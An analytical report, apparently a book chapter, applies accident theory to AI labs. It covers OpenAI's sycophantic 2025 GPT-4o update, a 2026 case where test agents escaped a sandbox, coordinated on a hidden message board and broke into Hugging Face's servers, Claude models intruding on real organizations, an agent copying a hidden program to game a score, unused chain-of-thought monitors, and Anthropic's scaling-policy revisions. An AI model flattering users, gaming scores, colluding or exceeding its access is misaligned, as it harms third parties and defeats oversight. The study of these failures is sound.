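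Sagan found many near misses behind this record. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the alarm to signal pilots to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them on the runway. The alarm, a safety measure, had interacted unexpectedly with the wiring fault to create a new danger, as Perrow's theory predicts.

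Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better, though he did not claim that it made accidental war certain. He also found that the military often learned little from its near misses, because units had reasons to protect their reputations. The officer on the runway did his job, as a defender of high reliability could fairly point out, but one incident doesn't show that the military was reliable overall. By the formula for clean records, 45 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out only a yearly chance above about 6.4%.

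The two theories can be compatible in practice. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* reports on a study of NASA's return to the Moon. The study accepts Perrow's view of highly complex systems but still recommends high-reliability habits, such as constantly watching for problems and distrusting simple explanations.

For documented hazards, high-reliability researchers probably offer better advice than Perrow. His theory concerns combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, but engineers had foreseen the leaking joint, the flooded site and the failed sensor. TEPCO could have sealed its doors despite the plant's complexity. Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident. Kroll and colleagues similarly reject the view that disasters such as Challenger and Fukushima were freak events arising from unforeseeable interactions,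 because people knew the hazards and did not act on them.

Perrow and Sagan help more with choosing a remedy, because an added safeguard can create new dangers. In several of the studies that Sedlar and colleagues review, people treated a new protective measure as a solution rather than a backup, and then took less care elsewhere. NASA, for example, kept citing Thiokol's second O-ring as a reason to fly, even though adding it had made the joint easier to bend.

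## Two warnings inside OpenAI: the 2025 GPT-4o update and the 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has described two occasions on which its staff noticed a problem with a model and the company proceeded anyway. In April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although some testers had misgivings. In July 2026 models in one of its safety tests broke into another company's systems, weeks after staff had seen models reach the internet without permission.

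Neither warning included a probability, and neither episode was a disaster on the scale of Challenger or Fukushima. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. The Challenger commission, by contrast, could question engineers and managers directly.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and encourage them to take risks.

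Part of the cause was a new training signal. OpenAI rates a model's answers during training and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

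Before the release, OpenAI scored the model on standard sets of questions. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. The scores were generally good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who were assigned to talk to the model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but none of its release checks tested for it.

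OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but released it because the users in the trial had liked it. The company later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' vague impression partly because the numbers looked like several separate pieces of evidence. But the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. User approval had also helped push the model towards flattery in training, so the trial shared a weakness with the training it was meant to check. The offline tests were too narrow to catch flattery, so the only relevant evidence was the testers' impression, which was also the only evidence not expressed as a number.

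The decision was less careless than it now sounds. People who test every new version probably often find something slightly off, and OpenAI has not published how often such doubts prove justified. OpenAI could also undo the release, whereas NASA could not undo a launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But waiting would have done little harm, because the old version worked and OpenAI could have tried the new one on more people first.

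OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Faults such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can now block a release, as safety risks already could. The company committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. This gives testers' impressions formal weight, though someone must still decide how strong an impression has to be to block a release. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial with volunteers for some releases.

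### Signals before the break-in

Fifteen months later, the warnings were much more specific. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which can use tools and pursue a task through many steps without help. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed environment without direct access to the internet.

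Agents got out of the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can now use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

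OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but in May some of them began leaving notes for one another in an internal service. The first came from an agent that needed a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The notes grew into an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has reported none |
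| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the internal service and it failed; responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
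| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

Before the break-in, OpenAI had more than six weeks to respond to the first observation and two weeks to respond to the June alert. The early July repair held for less than two days before agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

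Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week later, and then only indirectly. The alert of 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own network, and investigators recognized the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn that they were responsible.

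### Why the July response missed the earlier observations

The people leading the response on 5 July were dealing with a broken service and an apparent intruder. They removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know about the board or what communication between agents might mean. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June, which makes this another case of structural secrecy.

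OpenAI has explained only part of how this happened. The company wrote that misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and to whom, which suggests that these duties were unclear before. A researcher could easily have seen the notes as a quirk of training, while a security engineer saw a weakness to fix. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the working practices behind its response.

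The missing information mattered because fixing a security hole doesn't change an agent's tendency to look for one. In May the agents had looked for outside help because they could not finish their tasks. They had the same reason to do so in ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

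Training had probably made the tendency stronger. The research model was trained while agents had the message board and internet access, and OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication had become more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the model. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into the place where OpenAI kept it, copied it and earned a high score. Someone who knew all this on 6 July would have expected the agents to look for a new way out as soon as the old one closed.

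OpenAI learned much of this only when it reviewed its records, so its leaders could not have known all of it in July. They could still have learned from the May and June observations that agents were cooperating across separate tests and that the trouble had started long before the outage.

### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. None of them ran on the tests involved in the break-in.

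OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains this gap. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used internally and on its most advanced training runs. It considered these the riskiest activities because they could combine a capable model with tools and access to sensitive systems. A test inside a sandbox presumably looked safer. That ranking made sense only if the sandbox worked, and OpenAI had evidence from late May that agents could reach the internet when they were not supposed to.

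OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block hacking because it needed to measure the model's full ability. That need does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without stopping the model from doing anything. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though it has not said that cost was why it left these tests unmonitored.

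OpenAI says that its current monitors would have noticed the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably too favourable a test, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, and an alarm tuned on a known event will usually catch that event. A page also helps only if the person who receives it acts. The tool that raised the alert on 27 June worked, and responders correctly identified what the agents were doing.

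### How ambiguous the signals were

OpenAI's staff had reasons not to be alarmed. Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, occurs in every leading model, and most of it is as mundane as finding an answer on a public website. Developers often want models to discover shortcuts, so OpenAI finds it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from reward hacking in training. OpenAI also designs some systems so that agents communicate with each other. The ExploitGym test tells agents to attack software, so a responder who traced suspicious activity to it had an apparently innocent explanation.

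The break-in also had no precedent. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Before July, most people would have seen an agent's note asking for a missing file as a curiosity.

This defence is stronger for the notes than for the internet access. OpenAI was relying on isolation instead of other safeguards, so a failure of isolation weakened the case for running such tests at all, whatever the agents were trying to do. On 26 May, around the time of the team's observation, other agents were already using outsiders' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July attack, and has not said whether the team knew about it.

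By 5 July there was little ambiguity left, because responders had evidence that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service. They responded quickly and reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. But the precaution was narrow, like the FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots. OpenAI could have kept the tests stopped for another week or set up its monitors on them before restarting. Either step would have been reasonable even if no agent had ever attacked Hugging Face.

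The company judged itself slightly differently in two documents it published the same day. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary uses "should" instead of "could".

### What outside reviewers examined

According to OpenAI (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the company's findings, and a safety committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board after 8 July and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

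OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. Outside researchers at METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers within hours of meeting on the board. They broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

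METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's handling of the case, so it did not examine the decisions that matter most here. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. Official inquiries may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states have told the company to preserve documents.

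### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training and a new procedure for severe alerts. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

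The rule moves the burden of proof to those who want to continue. In June the test kept running because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done, because they had confirmed that the agents were moving through the network. Lund's team at Thiokol would have had a much stronger position under such a rule, since nobody could prove that the cold joint was safe.

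Such a rule will stop many harmless tests. In the earlier example, reviewers raised 29 alarms for every real hazard. Interrupting 29 tests for a few hours each to prevent one break-in would probably still be worthwhile, because a test can resume afterward and loses far less from an interruption than a launch or a power plant would.

The rule's weak point is deciding which alerts are severe. It covers only the highest class, and in August OpenAI was still working out which behaviours would trigger which response. If pauses become frequent and most prove unnecessary, staff will be tempted to classify the next alert as less severe, which would repeat the cycle of relaxed limits in Heimann's theory.

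OpenAI is also changing its incident plan to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Control over restarts is the change most relevant to the decision of 7 July, but it will help only if the person approving a restart is told what other teams have seen.

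### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

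The tests came from an outside firm, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the models had internet access although their instructions said they did not. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and stresses that its models, unlike OpenAI's, used an open path to the internet. The argument is fair for the start of each incident, but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7's four runs, in which the model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it realized its target was real.

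Anthropic's case also differs from OpenAI's in that no one at Anthropic appears to have seen a warning and set it aside. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had properly reviewed. Reading a sample would probably not have helped, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Automated searches can cover that many, but they can't find incidents in files they leave out. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

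Meta confirmed on 6 August that one of its models had also exploited a security weakness after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to Fortune (2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, The News reported. According to a news story quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests run by Irregular, and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

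Labs that use the same testing firm can be affected by the same mistakes, so several clean reports from such tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Allowing a model to use the internet also carries risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and still took unauthorized actions.

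These disclosures give some support to OpenAI's claim that the danger was hard to recognize, since other capable companies had also missed it. But they do not excuse the decisions made in June and July, because OpenAI's staff had specific alerts about their own agents.

### The two episodes against the six mechanisms

The ratings in this table have the same meaning as those for the four earlier cases.

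| Mechanism | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outcomes as proof | Strong: good trial results outweighed the testers' doubts | Weak: earlier escapes had caused no known serious harm, but no record shows that this reassured staff |
| Rare events underweighted | None found | None found |
| Information lost | Weak: those deciding knew of the doubts | Strong: the July leaders did not know of the message board |
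| Burden of proof moved | Strong: the testers had only an impression to set against the scores | Moderate: the test continued after a confirmed alert, for reasons OpenAI has not published |
| Certain cost, invisible benefit | Weak: a delay would have postponed a popular update | Weak: monitoring is expensive, but OpenAI has not cited the expense |
| Dependent overseer | Weak: OpenAI reviewed its own model | Weak: OpenAI supervised its own tests |

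The GPT-4o episode most resembles the Challenger teleconference, in which engineers had a sound concern but could not quantify it. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the 737 MAX, where people in separate groups each knew part of the danger. The Hugging Face incident also included a near miss, the outage of 4 July, which OpenAI treated mainly as a fault to repair.

OpenAI had already learned in 2025 to take a warning seriously even when the measurements looked good, but it wrote that lesson into its rules for releasing models to the public. The staff who handled the June alert were supervising an internal test, mostly of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and those rules contained no instruction to stop the test.

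## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's release rules did not tell staff when to stop an internal test. Almost three years earlier, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic had published a more general promise to pause its own work if its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI lab. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

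### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

The policy began with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. Each threshold had a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under an if-then commitment, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it was about to build a model that needed safeguards the company did not have. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

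Such a promise helps mainly because the company makes the hard decision before it is under pressure. Thiokol's engineers proposed their 53°F limit on the eve of a launch, and Mulloy objected that it was a new rule. If NASA had adopted the limit a year earlier, the engineers would only have had to check the temperature. A capability threshold also makes a clean record irrelevant, since years without a catastrophe do not change what a model can do. And a company that breaks a public promise loses trust at once, so carrying on has a visible downside too.

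The design did much less about dependent oversight, because Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

The policy also had an escape clause, which broadened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

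### The safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It did so because it could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model did. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. The safeguards include programs that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model.

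Anthropic treated uncertainty about its model as a reason to add safeguards, whereas at Thiokol uncertainty about the cold had counted in favour of launching. But this was not the hardest test of the policy, because Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model. The safeguards took a great deal of work, but once they were ready, Anthropic could release it.

### Version 3.0

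Through the 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, left out that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the latest edition, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

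| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply such safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
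| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument covering users, insiders, thieves and the AI itself |

Some of the recommendations in the right-hand column were once Anthropic's own promises. The most concrete was security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the change weakened only its promises about future models.

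Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

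That reverses the default of May 2025, when doubt about a model was enough to trigger the safeguards. The policy now requires a delay only if Anthropic is confident about its competitors, so work can continue when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe. Several companies are building similar models, so the total risk depends on all of them. If one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

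This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what its competitors already create. Suppose competitors' models create a 2% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's would add 0.1 percentage points. If Anthropic's research and example cut the competitors' risk by a tenth, the total falls to about 1.9%, and Anthropic should keep developing models. If they cut it by only a fiftieth, the total rises to about 2.06%, and Anthropic should stop.

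Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be negative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Other labs can use the same argument, and OpenAI's framework also has a clause on competitors. If twenty developers each added 0.1 percentage points, each could truthfully call its own share small, yet together they would create the whole 2%. Similarly, eight successive executives at the power plant by the river could each truthfully call a 1% chance of a flood small, though the risk accumulates over their combined tenures.

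Anthropic's other reason is that the old policy could have discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have obliged the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund explain that this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk. Boeing's employees acted on a similar incentive when they agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more training for pilots.

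Under the policy in force in early 2026, if a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only a higher one.

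Removing the pause is one way to encourage honesty about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Another is to let someone outside the company decide, which would have allowed the pause to stay. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ultimately judge such questions, but says no well-established organizations yet exist to do the kind of review it has in mind.

### Risk Reports, roadmaps and reviewers

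Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the pause. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and admit when the absolute risk is high even if its own share is small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve it.

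This improves on the old policy in one respect. TEPCO held its 15.7-metre estimate for almost three years before the regulator saw it, and a company that must publish its risk assessments every few months can't easily do that. But a published report can still repeat old mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One relies on the clean record of the company's earlier models, which applies only partly to a new model. The other three concern how Anthropic trains and tests its models, and the report lists ways the whole assessment might be wrong.

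Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", and it judges for itself whether it has met them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out in February to build an internal system that found ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It finished in October, almost three months early. That goal had a measurable standard, but an earlier one, to launch ambitious security research projects, required only that the projects start.

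Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the report omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves their selection. They see nearly everything and publish their own comments. They have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, but Anthropic does not yet require the board to wait for them, so the board can decide before it sees their comments.

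At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each report in full. Staff can raise possible violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer go to a board member. Anthropic must investigate complaints, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

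Thiokol's engineers had no comparable way around their managers. But the channel covers breaches of the policy, and dropping the pause left fewer decisions that could breach it. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule would be in the same position as someone at the FAA in early 2019, when reviewers had found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

### The critics' case

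Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic of the first version that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

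Anthropic's defenders can point to the escape clause and the company's stated right to revise the policy. An early critic, in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, complained that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic presented it misleadingly. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that he and many colleagues gave a "much more ironclad" impression of the commitments in 2023 and 2024, and that this showed poor judgement.

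Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks that Anthropic should have kept the old policy just because it had promised to. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to break the rule. But he objects that a promise does not bind a company that can withdraw it when keeping it becomes burdensome, so he now treats the policy as a statement of intentions. Chris Painter of METR warned that without a threshold that stops work, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

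Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They became more positive on closer study, since they had never thought a pause likely and saw little value in a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Even so, they think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, and that it is still largely "grading its own homework".

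Their case for honesty is a persuasive reason to change the document. It is less reassuring about the danger, because honestly stating that a company will not stop leaves the risk unchanged.

The criticism had grown by late November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it came from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. Williams and Freund had noted earlier in the year that some people no longer trusted the company's commitments. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building larger models and campaign for a pause, while Williams and Freund want it to push harder for regulation.

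### November 2026

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

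Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had to, which fits its argument about honesty, but there are other explanations. The statement appeared in a share prospectus, and the law punishes companies that mislead investors. The declaration also committed the company to much less than it would have under the old policy. It does not clearly trigger even the outside review, because that rule applies when a Risk Report covers a particular model that crosses the threshold.

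On 30 November Amodei announced a delay. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco's CNN story, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), describes a pause in general releases.

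So Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it to. Amodei presents the delay as voluntary and still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors did not expect a six-week delay to cost it much. But a voluntary delay depends on who is in charge and how much pressure they face, and Anthropic has not published a test that its safeguards must pass before training starts. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but six weeks is probably too short to settle whether he was.

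### Learning or normalization

A company that keeps revising its safety rules may be learning, or it may be normalizing deviance, coming to accept risks it once ruled out. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, its language should become more permissive, and its provisions about competitors should become more entrenched. They leave the test to others, and Anthropic's dated list of changes allows a rough attempt.

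| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's explanation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interval between tests extended from three months to six; fixed test methods dropped; threshold for AI research added | Rushed tests were worse, and the science was immature | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Weapons threshold added; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Abilities do not fall into neat levels | Mixed |
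| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders removed from ASL-3 | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause dropped; Risk Reports and roadmap added | One company cannot control the total risk | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Mostly neutral |
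| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust gains power to request reviews and approve reviewers | None given in the list | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons redefined | To match the threat better | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; full reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; redactions disclosed | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive | Mixed |

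Version 3.0 is the best evidence for normalization. Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the change, and its allowance for competitors had grown from an emergency exception in 2023 into the basis of the whole policy. But no single competitive event explains the timing. Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025, 13 months before it appeared, so linking its publication date to recent news could easily mislead.

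Most of the other explanations are technical, which looks more like learning. In 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, one set of tests had finished three days late, and others had not shown that a model with six times as much effective computing power would still be below the threshold, as the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. Publishing the shortfalls was to its credit, and less frequent tests may well be better tests. But Anthropic had learned that its rules were hard to follow, not that the danger was smaller, and the test proposed by Barkett and colleagues does not distinguish between these lessons.

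The AI research threshold shows how hard it can be to classify a revision. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, the threshold requires a factor of about 81 in a year. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Each change made the definition more precise, as one would expect if Anthropic were learning, but the last also made the threshold harder to cross.

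Anthropic also changed several rules shortly before they would have mattered. It dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level less than two months before it activated ASL-3. Eight days before the activation, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It abolished the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. Similarly, NASA signed its waiver for the booster joint a week before a launch. The timing could be innocent, since people discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from changing it.

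In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had entered other organizations' systems. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had listed hacking as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed the references to it. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the latest version was still 3.4, dated 8 July, so the incidents had not yet changed the text. Anthropic did respond outside the policy by stopping its hacking tests and later delaying a model. The policy covers only the most extreme harms, and the company may believe that hacking will not cause them.

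On balance, the removal of the pause fits normalization better than learning, while the new reports and powers of review fit learning better. Eight revisions are too few for a firm conclusion, and Anthropic itself gave the stated reasons for them. The record also can't show whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise, because in the 29 months the promise stood, the company never declared that a model had crossed a threshold for which it lacked the safeguards.

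## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 training pauses

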